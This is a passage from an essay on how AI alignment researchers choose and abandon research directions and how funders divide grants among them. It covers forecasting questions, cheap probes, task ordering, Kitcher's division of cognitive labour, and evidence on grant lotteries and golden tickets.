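The question about auditors has a clear yes or no answer. Guessing is unlikely to produce a yes, since tossing a coin for each model would reach 16 only about once in 170 attempts. The question is useful for building up forecasters' records and for testing whether two camps really disagree. If the auditing group says 75 per cent and the theorists say 20, the result will favour one of them. If both say 60, the result will do little to show who understands the subject better, and the funder should look for another question. Forecasters will ignore the chance that the project collapses if the question is void when nobody runs the audit, so the funder should ask about that chance separately. A yes would also be evidence only about planted faults.

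The panel question gets closer to what the funder wants to know, but the verdict will be noisy. Suppose the panel recognises a valuable theory, or a worthless one, 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster who knew the theory's true value should then say 80 or 20 per cent, and would score 0.16 on average. A forecaster who knew nothing about the theory but everything about the panellists could score close to a perfect zero. The question therefore rewards people for predicting the panel's taste. A funder can reduce this problem by drawing the panel at random from a long list after the forecasts are in, with members from more than one camp. It can also ask about something each panellist has done instead of a general impression. A panel question is still useful for slow work that can't be tested yet, and today's reviewers may be more careful if they know they will have to answer for their scores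 later.

Agreement about how a project scores on one such proxy wouldn't establish how it scores on the others. According to the Center for Open Science, SCORE's measures of a finding's credibility were only weakly related to one another. A theory could easily persuade a panel and never lead to a test that works.

Nobody can resolve the question about catastrophe, because that would require comparing the actual future with one in which nobody developed the theory. A probability can still help summarise what someone believes, and two people who answer 2 per cent and 40 per cent have a disagreement they can discuss. But nobody will be able to score their answers, so a confident number deserves no more trust than a confident opinion. In practice, the question is useful for asking each person what they would expect to see by 2028 if they were right, then turning those expectations into questions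 that can be resolved. Those questions will miss some of what matters, and a funder who backs only directions with clean questions will make the streetlight mistake Wentworth describes, favouring work that is easy to assess over work that matters more.

### Few traders, and traders with influence

Prediction markets need traders, and a small field may not have enough. Gordon and colleagues' markets averaged 76 trades each, and 90 per cent of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69. In the first round of Chandrashekar and colleagues' study, which offered 50 dollars of free credit per person, 136 people signed up and 64 traded, about 48 of them on each finding. A question about one alignment theory might interest only ten people who understand the theory.

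In a market that thin, one person can set the price. The markets in Gordon and colleagues' data used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase. It followed a logarithmic rule. Under that rule, if the organiser is willing to lose at most 69 dollars on a question, a trader can push the price from 50 to 80 per cent for about 92 dollars, and gets 139 dollars back if the answer is yes. For a group hoping for a large grant, that is a cheap way to advertise its work. In a busy market other traders would profit by pushing the price back down, but here there may be nobody else watching.

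For a small field, private forecasts from everyone who knows the subject are probably the better choice, because one person can shift the average only a little. Gordon and colleagues found that using the share of people who gave a probability above 50 per cent worked better than averaging the probabilities. The average error was 0.39 for the share, 0.42 for the averaged probabilities and 0.38 for the markets.

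Forecasters who can influence the outcome are harder to deal with. Chandrashekar and colleagues barred anyone involved in the replications from forecasting, which excluded one person. In alignment, the people who understand a question best may be running the experiment, reviewing it or sitting on the panel. A researcher who forecast success can drop the most difficult test case, and a panellist who forecast a yes can vote yes. Barring them all might leave nobody worth asking. A funder can instead collect their forecasts, label them, leave them out of the average, and have someone who made no forecast resolve the question.

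Funding the directions with the best forecasts also helps those forecasts come true, because directions with more money produce more results. It is fairer to forecast what a group would achieve with a stated sum, but that forecast can be checked only if the group gets the money. Someone who wrongly dismisses a direction is then never proved wrong, because nobody funds the work. Scoring such forecasts requires funding a few low-rated directions anyway, chosen at random.

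## How a researcher can choose a direction, and when to leave it

A researcher usually has time for only one or two directions, while a funder can back several and see which does best. But a researcher can work on a direction for a month before committing to it.

Successful researchers have published plenty of advice on how to choose a direction, but they disagree with one another. Most of the advice describes what worked for the person giving it, and readers rarely hear from people who took the same risks and failed.

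### Where the advice conflicts

In *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk based on his thirty years as a mathematician at Bell Labs, Hamming argued that few scientists make significant contributions partly because most of them don't work on problems they themselves consider important. He used to ask colleagues at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. For Hamming, an important problem also needs an "attack", meaning a plausible way to begin. Antigravity would have enormous consequences, but he didn't count it as important because nobody has an attack on it.

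The biologist Uri Alon gives more weight to the researcher's own interests. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), he places problems on two axes, feasibility and interest, and rejects any problem if another is both more feasible and more interesting. The choice among the remaining problems depends on career stage. A new graduate student needs an easy problem that brings quick encouragement, while a new head of a laboratory can take on a grand challenge that divides into many smaller projects. To find out what really interests you, Alon suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. This question works badly in alignment, because much of the point of alignment research is to protect other people.

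Google DeepMind's interpretability team advises researchers to choose the most impactful problem that suits their comparative advantage, meaning what they can do better than most others in the field. The commenter who cited Newton and Darwin in reply would rather trust curiosity. Another responds that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the safety problem, and that safety researchers who simply follow it can do harm.

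Researchers also disagree about how soon to start. New members of Alon's laboratory must spend three months reading, discussing and planning before they commit to a problem, because a project that looks like months of work typically takes years. Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024) introduces a framework and a course on choosing problems developed by the bioengineer Michael Fischbach and his late mentor Christopher Walsh, who complain that scientists often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it. But Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, thinks people learn to choose by trying things and making predictions. He suggests that beginners take their first project or two from a mentor and run many quick experiments before they have a hypothesis. Part of this disagreement may come from how long experiments take, since an afternoon is often enough to try something on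 a language model but rarely enough in a biology laboratory.

None of these people compared researchers who followed their advice with researchers who did not. Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers and warns that his account is "massively flavoured by my own subjective experience". The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt reports in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* that he went from more than a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months. He credits his method with much of the improvement but says other changes helped too.

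### A procedure in six steps

The procedure below combines parts of this advice. It uses the example of a researcher who has twelve months of funding and is drawn to the theory of how neural networks come to have goals.

1. Write the theory of change backwards from the outcome, asking at each step what would have to happen first. The researcher wants developers to avoid releasing models with harmful goals. For that, they would need to predict a model's goals from its training. They would trust such predictions only if the theory had already worked on large models, and before that on small ones. If she started from the theory instead, she could almost always invent a story about why it matters.
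2. List the rival directions that could lead to the same outcome. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is a useful starting point, because it gives directions' theories of change, outputs and estimated staff. Her best alternative is a job building auditing tools.
3. Name the assumption most likely to sink each direction. The theory may fail because a network's goals depend on too many details of its training. The auditing tools may fail because skill at finding planted faults doesn't carry over to natural ones. It helps to ask a critic of each direction, since its supporters may have stopped noticing the weak point.
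4. Run a probe, a short and cheap piece of work done to learn whether a direction deserves a longer commitment. The researcher could train small networks in 20 situations where the theory and a simple rule predict different behaviour, and require the theory to be right in at least 15. A coin would pass this test about 2 per cent of the time, and a theory that is right in four cases out of five would pass about 80 per cent of the time. (Other kinds of test, such as replication or a planted answer, can also serve as probes.)
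5. Before starting the main work, write down what result would end it. For example, she might leave if the theory hasn't correctly predicted anything surprising about a large model within eight months. She should give a copy to someone who will ask her about it.
6. Review the decision on a fixed date, even if the work seems to be going well. Compare the direction with the best alternative available then, which may not be the one from the original list.

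### Do first what could fail soonest

Steinhardt recommends starting a project with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. He used to start with the easiest parts, then reach the hard part, find a fundamental obstacle and have to throw away most of what he had done. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because a long, tricky calculation may be almost certain to succeed, while a quick but unfamiliar task is more likely to make the project fail.

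In one of his examples, a project needs two tasks to succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while the hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the first task fails, the researcher can skip the second. Assuming failure shows only at the end of a task, starting with the easy one saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, and starting with the hard one saves 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should come first.

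Steinhardt says that this method soon becomes unmanageable with more tasks, because one has to compare every possible order. There is a shortcut, however. Comparing the two possible orders of any neighbouring pair shows that the expected time is shortest when tasks run from the highest to the lowest value of

priority = chance of failure / time

Steinhardt offers another rule for tasks where failure can become apparent at any moment. If a task succeeds with probability p and takes time T, then

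failure rate = ln(1/p) / T

This gives 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so the hard task should now come first. The two rules disagree only because the two orders are almost equally good. In the first version, the better order saves just 6 minutes out of about 250.

In other projects the order matters a great deal. Suppose someone wants to build a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, and the project has four parts that must all succeed. The numbers in this example are invented.

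| Part | Weeks | Chance of success | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a simple baseline on 50 hand-written lies | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Repeat the result on a second model | 3 | 60% | 0.13 |
| Build a full dataset | 6 | 90% | 0.017 |
| Make the detector fast enough for everyday use | 8 | 95% | 0.006 |

If the researcher works from the riskiest part to the safest, the project takes 6.5 weeks on average to either fail or be completed. In the reverse order, it takes 16.8 weeks on average. The chance of completing everything is 26 per cent either way, and a successful project takes 18 weeks. Starting with the riskiest part therefore saves time only when the project fails, which happens about three quarters of the time.

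A researcher can often save time by first looking for a quick way to test whether a task is feasible, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. Before preparing a large dataset, one can download a few thousand examples and read some of them. Another method is to replace one component with an ideal version and measure how much the result improves. Suppose a group plans to spend a year improving its descriptions of a model's internal features so that an auditing agent can find planted faults. It could first write perfect descriptions by hand for a small model built for the purpose. If the agent still can't find the faults, better descriptions won't help. A theorist can look for a counterexample to the main claim before trying to prove it.

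Steinhardt admits that the numbers in his examples are made up and that nobody can estimate such probabilities well, so he sorts tasks into rough bands instead. He estimates time better, with an average error of about 30 per cent when he has been practising. These estimates are good enough to rank the tasks in the table, where the priorities differ by large factors. The method is less useful for a theory that can fail without anyone noticing, because researchers then learn little even from completing a task.

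### What a probe is worth

A probe takes time that the researcher could have spent on the work itself. To see when a probe is worthwhile, suppose the theory, direction A, has a 10 per cent chance of being sound and is worth 100 units of research value if it is, and nothing if it isn't. Its expected value is 10. The auditing job, direction B, has an expected value of 7.5, so without more information she should choose A.

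A one-month probe comes out positive 80 per cent of the time if the theory is sound and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. (The second figure is much higher than a coin's 2 per cent because a theory can be right about small networks and wrong about large ones.) Then

chance of a positive result = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

chance that A is sound after a positive result = 0.08 / 0.26 = 31 per cent

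chance that A is sound after a negative result = 0.02 / 0.74 = 2.7 per cent

After a positive result, A is worth about 31, so she continues with it. After a negative result, A is worth only 2.7, so she takes the auditing job. Her expected value is now 0.08 × 100 + 0.74 × 7.5, or 13.55. The table compares this with a less reliable probe, which is positive 60 per cent of the time for a sound theory and 40 per cent for an unsound one. It also accounts for the time spent on the probe, on the assumption that value is proportional to the time left, so a month-long probe reduces the value by a twelfth.

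| | No probe | 80/20 probe | 60/40 probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive result | – | 26% | 42% |
| Value of A after a positive result | – | 30.8 | 14.3 |
| Value of A after a negative result | – | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Expected value before the cost | 10 | 13.55 | 10.35 |
| Expected value with 11 of 12 months left | 10 | 12.4 | 9.5 |

Only the first probe is worth the time it takes. On the same assumptions, it would still be worth running if it took three months, while the second would have to take less than about 12 days. The less reliable a signal is, the less time it is worth spending to get it. In a field where most early signals are poor, a researcher may do better to pick a direction and start than to spend half a year on inconclusive probes, unless she can make the probes more reliable.

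The probe improves her choice only when the result is negative, because she would have chosen A anyway. If no result would make her leave, the probe can't help her decide. This can happen even if she is perfectly rational. For example, if the auditing job were worth 5 instead of 7.5, she would stay with A after either result of the 60/40 probe.

It can also happen through wishful thinking. If she explains away half of the negative results from the 80/20 probe, its gain falls by half, from 3.55 to about 1.8, before subtracting the value of the month it takes. After subtracting that, the gain is 0.8 instead of 2.4. She should therefore choose the pass mark before she sees the result.

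Even after a positive result from the better probe, the theory is unsound 69 per cent of the time. When few directions are sound, early promise often disappears in this way. One example is sparse autoencoders, the tool that Google DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the tool at first seemed promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality data, but they found that simple baselines could do about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" than those its authors had posted a few months earlier.

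The DeepMind team's test on unfamiliar data, which helped to change its priorities, resembles the probes described in step 4. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but a simple linear classifier, which takes little compute to train, did better. Comparison with a simple rival method on a real task is a good first probe for almost any new technique, though it's easier to see in hindsight that the team should have run this one sooner.

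There is some evidence that scientists gain from trying things out. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific laboratories allocate resources, used simulations to estimate that the laboratories would have produced substantially less and received fewer citations if they had stuck to what already looked best. The estimate depends on a model of how the laboratories make decisions, and citations are a doubtful measure of value, but few other studies of research choices use data at all.

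### Deciding that a direction has failed

A failed experiment is weak evidence against a direction. Steinhardt points out that someone who tries an approach once has usually tried a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out. A project with three interdependent steps and ten options for each has 1,000 combinations. Nobody can try them all, so he asks why each attempt failed and whether the same reason rules out the whole approach. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the data he had after two weeks.

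He sets a high standard for ruling out an idea. Losing enthusiasm isn't enough, though he treats pessimism as a good reason to look for a proof that the approach can't work. If he looks hard and doesn't find one, he often becomes more optimistic. He is also less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless they come with an explanation of what went wrong. Alice in Wentworth's essay, who left after a few months without results, would therefore help the next person most by explaining what blocked her.

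Sometimes a direction doesn't fail outright but produces no result. How much a researcher can learn from this depends on how soon a sound direction would have produced one. Suppose the 80/20 probe was positive, so the theory has a 31 per cent chance of being sound, and a sound theory would have a 20 per cent chance of giving a clear result in any month. After eight months without a result, the chance that the theory is sound has dropped to 7 per cent, just low enough to make the auditing job the better choice. If a sound theory would have only a 5 per cent chance of giving a result each month, the chance that the theory is sound is still 23 per cent after the same eight months.

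A deadline that is reasonable for experimental work may be far too short for theory. Before starting, the researcher can ask people on both sides how quickly they would expect results if the direction were sound. If its supporters can't give even a rough answer, she can't learn from a lack of results, and should count that against joining them.

Lakatos and Feyerabend argued about deadlines for whole research programmes. An individual researcher has an easier decision, because she can leave if her next year would be better spent elsewhere, without claiming that the theory is false or that everyone else should leave too.

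The most useful early warning is a success criterion that keeps changing. A theory might at first be meant to predict the behaviour of large models, a year later that of small ones, then to explain behaviour people had already observed, and finally to clarify concepts. Each change may seem reasonable at the time. Nanda's *My Research Process* warns that too little scepticism "just feels like doing research", so a researcher needs a dated record of what she originally hoped to show.

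But changing the goal is sometimes right. Alon describes a phase he calls "the cloud", in which experiments stop working and every assumption seems wrong. A researcher working on problem B may notice a new problem, C, while in the cloud. Alon says it makes sense to pursue C if it is more interesting and more feasible than B. She can check her motives by treating C as a new direction and putting it through the procedure from the beginning, with its own rivals and stopping rule. If she wouldn't have chosen C over the auditing job at the start, she is probably choosing it now to avoid admitting that B failed. She should also be suspicious if every new goal is easier than the last.

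Hamming advised researchers to make a significant shift of field about every seven years, even when their work is successful, because people use up their ideas. He gave no evidence for the number, and seven years is a long time in AI. It might be more practical for alignment researchers to seriously consider other directions whenever a new generation of models changes what they can test.

### Your own judgement or someone else's

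Nanda sensibly advises beginners to let a mentor choose their first project or two, so that they benefit from the mentor's years of experience. Relying on a mentor's choices is a poor long-term plan, because the beginner may learn to carry out projects without learning to choose them. One remedy is for the beginner to write down a verdict on each possible project before hearing the mentor's, then ask about the differences.

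Deference can also keep a whole group working in the wrong direction. One commenter on the DeepMind essay, who had left interpretability off a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety, blames the field's long enthusiasm for it on a culture of "genius worship" and says the outcome was foreseeable. That claim is easier to make after a prominent team has changed its mind, and the team doesn't rule out that its more ambitious goals could still work with more time. Still, a researcher who can't explain why her direction matters without mentioning who believes in it has probably deferred too much.

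One sign that researchers trust their own judgement too much is that they can't state the best objection to their work in terms a critic would accept. Another is that they answer every objection by saying the critic hasn't understood. Hamming recalled that Darwin wrote down evidence against his own beliefs because he knew he would otherwise forget it. A researcher can do the same and bring the list to each review.

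### Crowded and neglected directions

In a crowded direction, someone else will often get a result soon after you would have. If they would have published it six months later, your contribution is those six months, plus whatever you did better. In a neglected direction, it may be years before anyone else gets the same result. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that the DeepMind team now recommends. That is tiny by the standards of most sciences, but it may be enough for two groups to run the same obvious experiment in the same month.

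A direction may be neglected because several people tried it and left without writing anything about it, so neglect alone is not a reason to choose it. It's worth spending a few days looking for those people before joining. A neglected direction also has fewer tools and fewer people who can spot a mistake.

Opinions about which topics are promising can change quickly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts recalls that text generation was a niche topic before it came to define AI, and that reinforcement learning was unfashionable until it suddenly became popular in 2022. Because he has seen such changes, he is reluctant to steer anyone away from a whole field and prefers to judge its claims one by one. However, his examples are all topics that became popular, and many unfashionable topics never do.

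*A Quest for Knowledge*, a theoretical economics paper, suggests a compromise. In its model, answering one question also improves people's guesses about nearby ones. The most valuable discoveries lie between existing results that are far apart, but not too far. If the results are close together, people could already guess the answer, and if they are very far apart, one answer doesn't help much with the rest of the gap. An alignment researcher might therefore look for a question that connects two established lines of work, such as auditing and theory, before joining the largest group or starting alone. The model doesn't account for which questions matter for safety, so this is only a hint about where to look.

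A researcher has probably joined a crowded direction for the wrong reasons if she keeps choosing experiments to stay ahead of another group. In a neglected one, the warning sign is a year in which nobody outside has used, tested or criticised the work. (Whether the field as a whole has too many people in one direction is a question for its funders.)

### How much publishable work to do

Someone who publishes nothing for three years may not be able to stay in the field. But Nanda warns that aiming for a conference paper from the start can lead researchers to choose questions because they look good, and to collect the kinds of evidence reviewers like instead of trying to find out what is true. Alon similarly criticizes biologists who choose problems based on which journals might publish the results, in the hope of getting a job and tenure.

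A short, safe side project can make a researcher much less likely to end up with nothing to publish. Suppose that a year on a risky theory has a 30 per cent chance of producing something publishable. If she spends three months of that year on a safe project with an 80 per cent chance, and the theory's chance falls in proportion to the time left, to 22.5 per cent, then her risk of having nothing to show drops from 70 per cent to about 16 per cent. In exchange, she gives up a quarter of her time on the theory. That seems worthwhile if her contract ends in a year, but not if she has a permanent post. It also works only if she stops at one side project, and it usually fails because the safe project leads to a safe follow-up.

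A researcher may not need a separate project if she writes up her probes. A negative result with a good explanation can be published. Smith and colleagues released theirs as an informal post because they didn't think it suited a paper. Nanda argues that people underrate writing up their work, which helps them find holes in their own reasoning. He typically recommends starting the write-up a month before a conference deadline.

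When career incentives determine a researcher's choices, the signs are fairly easy to notice. She starts to describe her plans by conference deadline, or drops a question because reviewers wouldn't like the answer. Never publishing is the opposite mistake, and it is harder to notice because it can look like high standards. If someone has put off writing for a third time because the theory is nearly ready, a colleague should ask to see a draft.

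## How a funder can divide money among directions and applicants

A researcher who picks the wrong direction loses a few years of her own time, but a funder who makes that mistake with every grant can leave a whole field without alternatives. Funders have to decide how much to give each direction and which applicants to support within it. Ranking all applications in a single list makes both decisions at once. In a contested field, this tends to divide the money among directions by accident, because the winning direction depends on how many panel members come from each camp.

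### Why back a direction that looks worse

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that one of two methods is more likely to work, so they all choose it, and if it fails, nobody finds the structure. The community would do better if a few of them used the other method.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move a continent. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory, and Kitcher thinks this was good for geology, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable given the evidence.

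A funder can make this kind of choice deliberately. Suppose there is money for ten teams and there are two directions, which the funder thinks are sound with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If a direction is sound, each team working on it has a 0.2 chance of success. With n teams,

chance that a direction succeeds = chance that it is sound × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The table below gives the expected value of each split, where each direction that succeeds counts as 1. The last column shows the result if the funder has the two probabilities the wrong way round.

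| Teams on the favourite | Teams on the other | Expected value | If the probabilities are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

A 7–3 split is the best choice, because extra teams on the same direction add less and less. The first team on the favourite adds 0.12 and the fifth adds only 0.05, while the first team on the other direction adds 0.06. If the funder assigns teams one at a time, the fifth should therefore go to the direction that looks worse. Kitcher derives a general formula for returns that diminish in this way, and it can be written as

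teams on the favourite = N / 2 + ln(p₁ / p₂) / 2k

Here N is the number of teams, p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, and k measures how quickly a direction responds to effort (0.223 in this example). The formula gives 6.6 teams.

The last column may matter more to a funder who doesn't trust the estimates. If the probabilities are reversed, a 7–3 split loses about 0.09, while putting everything on the favourite loses half its value. The funder can also account for how important success in each direction would be. If success in the second direction would be worth twice as much as success in the first, the two are equally attractive and the best split is 5–5.

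Splitting the money isn't always right. The table adds the two directions' chances of success, which makes sense if both successes are worth having or if only one direction can be sound. If both could be sound and a second success would add nothing, a 7–3 split gives a 0.55 chance of success, barely more than the 0.54 from funding only the favourite. The split would then be useful mainly to protect against bad estimates.

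The best division also depends on the funder's budget and on what other funders support. A funder who can pay for only three teams, in a field nobody else funds, should put all three on the favourite direction. But if other funders already support eight teams on that direction and none on its rival, the next team is worth three times as much on the rival. Small funders therefore need to know what the large ones are funding before they choose.

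Kitcher also considers directions where the first few workers achieve little and progress speeds up only once enough people have joined. If it takes all ten teams to realise such a direction's full potential, his equation gives 0.54 for a 7–3 split and 0.60 for backing the favourite alone. A funder who thinks a neglected direction needs shared tools or a group of people who can check one another's work should pay for several teams at once or for none, because a disappointing report from one isolated grant would be weak evidence against the direction.

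These models are very simple. In Kitcher's, scientists know how many people use each method and how likely each method is to work. Michael Weisberg criticises the models in a project also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*. He and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions qualitatively changes the behaviour of both Kitcher's model and a related one by Michael Strevens. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that scientists will divide themselves up well without help. It is less serious for a funder, who can impose a split but still has to guess the probabilities. The earlier survey rankings of directions are too imprecise to distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5, so a funder should treat a 7–3 split as "most, but not all".

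### Giving up too early

Even a field that starts with several directions can lose them quickly if everyone hears the same discouraging news. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows in a computer simulation that researchers who know less about one another's results take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the truth. Zollman (2009) applies the idea to stomach ulcers. Most doctors dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in the 1950s failed to find any. They took it seriously again only in the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that it was largely right.

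In the simulation, each researcher can use an old method that succeeds half the time or a new one that is slightly better, but nobody knows at first that it is better. Researchers use whichever method they believe is better and update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone goes back to the old method, nobody collects more data on the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent. A run of unlucky results is more likely to cause this when everyone sees it at once.

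Suppose a new auditing method in alignment finds 60 per cent of planted faults, compared with 50 per cent for the old one, and a group abandons it if it finds fewer than half the faults in a pilot study of ten models. If the whole field relies on one pilot, it will abandon the better method 17 per cent of the time. If three groups each run their own pilot without hearing about the others, all three will abandon it only 0.5 per cent of the time.

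But isolation can also keep a group using a worse method. If the new method finds only 40 per cent of the faults, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the three isolated groups carries on with it. According to passages quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warns that limiting information and having stubborn researchers can each help, but that together they make disagreement last too long.

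The benefit of isolation also disappears when the evidence is better. Zollman's simulation set the new method's success rate at 50.1 per cent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran it with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They found that less communication helped only when the methods differed slightly, there were few researchers, and each researcher collected little data at a time. Otherwise it only slowed the researchers down. In the auditing example, if the new method found 80 per cent of the faults, a ten-model pilot would lead to its rejection less than 1 per cent of the time, so there would be little to gain from running three pilots in isolation.

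Parts of alignment fit the difficult conditions fairly well, since the field is small and many of its experiments are too. A funder can pay for larger pilots and doesn't need to stop researchers from talking to each other. With 100 models instead of ten, the chance of wrongly abandoning the 60 per cent method falls from 17 per cent to about 2 per cent. Where a larger study is impossible, as it often is in theoretical work, the funder can promise to support a few teams for a fixed period, even if they get one bad result. These teams can read everything their critics write and still have time to respond.

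### Average scores, lotteries and lone supporters

Once a funder has decided to support, say, seven auditing teams and three theory teams, it can rank the applicants in each direction separately. The usual method is to average the reviewers' scores and fund the highest-ranked proposals. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores, but it can give a low rank to a proposal that one reviewer loves and the others dislike.

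A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one ticket per round since 2017. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year. In one set of Swiss applications, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line and so might have used a golden ticket.

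These examples come from *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), which tests the idea behind golden tickets on papers submitted to ICLR, the machine learning conference. Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 and asked which ones it should have accepted if it had had room for 10% more papers each year. He scored each paper by how often other authors cited it within two years, as a percentile among all submissions from the same year. He then compared several selection rules by the scores of the papers they chose.

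To find lone supporters, Wang measured the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, then subtracted the gap expected from its average score and number of reviewers.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
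| Strongest lone supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers with the highest averages ranked 7.75 percentile points above those with the strongest lone supporters, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The lone supporters' choices did no better than a random draw. Wang also compared 698 pairs of rejected papers, matched by average score. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the usual bar for acceptance. Across the pairs, the difference in citations was close to zero.

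The result is weaker evidence against golden tickets than it first appears. Wang's measure of lone support leaves out whatever the average score could have predicted, which is the right way to test whether enthusiasm adds information. But a real reviewer with a ticket would not ignore the other scores. She would probably choose the rejected proposal she liked best, which is closer to the rule in the second row, and that rule did almost as well as the average. She might also know something that her score doesn't show, as Wang points out. He says that testing this would require data from a funder such as Villum Fonden.

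His measure is also a poor test of golden tickets, which are meant to find rare, exceptional projects. He used average citations over two or three years, when unusual work is at its greatest disadvantage, and could trace citations for only 70 per cent of the rejected papers. In alignment, a lone supporter may be the only panellist from a rival camp, and we can't learn much about that situation from a machine learning conference. Still, given his results, a funder with money for one more grant should have a reason for spending it on a golden ticket rather than on the runner-up.

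Funders who use lotteries assume the opposite, that the panel can't usefully distinguish among the remaining applicants. The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots in one of its schemes after reviewers have screened out weak applications. Wang's results don't count against this approach, because he drew at random from all rejected papers, including the bad ones. Near the cutoff, noise in grant scores makes the ranking almost meaningless. When extra money let a US heart and lung institute fund 165 grants it would have rejected based on their ranking, their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the cutoff.

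Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured the lottery by about two to one, and scientists surveyed elsewhere said they accept a draw after peer review but not instead of it. Their approval matters to a funder who needs good people to apply, but it doesn't show whether the winners do better research.

A funder that awards grants by lottery could measure their effect by following both the winners and the losers. If it draws ten winners from 20 applicants every year for five years, it will have 50 of each. The standard error of the difference between them would be 0.2 standard deviations, so the funder would reliably detect only a large effect. The comparison wouldn't show whether a panel would have chosen better. To test that, the funder would have to award some grants by the panel's ranking and others by lottery, then compare the two sets of winners.

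For a small alignment funder, a reasonable compromise is to fund the applicants in each direction with clearly the highest average scores and draw lots among those too close to separate. If it wants to try a golden ticket, it can reserve one grant a year and record which runner-up would otherwise have received the money. After ten years it would have only ten pairs of applicants to compare, so several funders would need to pool their records to learn much.

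### Relying on managers, people or prizes

Some funders, such as ARPA-E, the US agency for advanced energy research, let one programme manager choose projects instead of a panel. ARPA-E's managers tend to choose proposals that reviewers disagree about or describe as creative, and Wang cites a study that found no significant reduction in the projects' short-term performance. A manager can also choose projects that complement one another, which a panel scoring each application separately can't easily do. The danger is that a whole portfolio depends on one person's taste. In a contested field, a funder might appoint a manager from each camp and give each a fixed budget, so that neither has to persuade the other.

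A funder can also support people and let them choose their own projects. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The institute gave its investigators several years and great freedom, and tolerated early failure, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and specified results in advance. The Howard Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to move into new topics.

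Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. But the institute didn't choose the biologists at random, so it may have picked people who would have done well anyway, for reasons the comparison missed. Its investigators also already had strong records. An alignment funder would have more trouble finding such people, since few researchers in the field have a long record and the experts disagree about which records are good. But this kind of support lets researchers admit that a project has failed, because their salary doesn't depend on it, and that is especially useful in alignment.

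Prizes avoid forecasting, because the funder pays only after somebody has succeeded. They also affect how researchers spread out across directions. Kitcher points out that a scientist who wants to win a prize has a reason to avoid a crowded method, because her chance of winning falls as more people use it. He shows that ambition can produce a better division of labour than a pure desire for truth.

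In the example with ten teams, this works only partly. Suppose each team picks the direction that gives it the best chance of winning a prize, and all the teams in a successful direction are equally likely to win. One team will leave the favourite, because it has a 6 per cent chance of winning alone in the other direction and a 5.4 per cent chance as one of ten. No other team will follow. The resulting 9–1 split has an expected value of 0.58, which is better than having everyone on the favourite but worse than a 7–3 split.

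Prizes suit well-defined problems, such as proving a stated conjecture. But a prize for clarifying what a goal is would only move the argument from the grant panel to the prize jury. Competitors also need money to live on while they work, so prizes favour people who already have a salary.

### How alignment's funders decide

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the best-known large funder of alignment research. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff investigate possible grants, ask advisers for opinions and recommend an amount. For at least two grants, one in 2019 and a larger one in 2020, it instead set the amount by combining the separate judgements of the members of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support.

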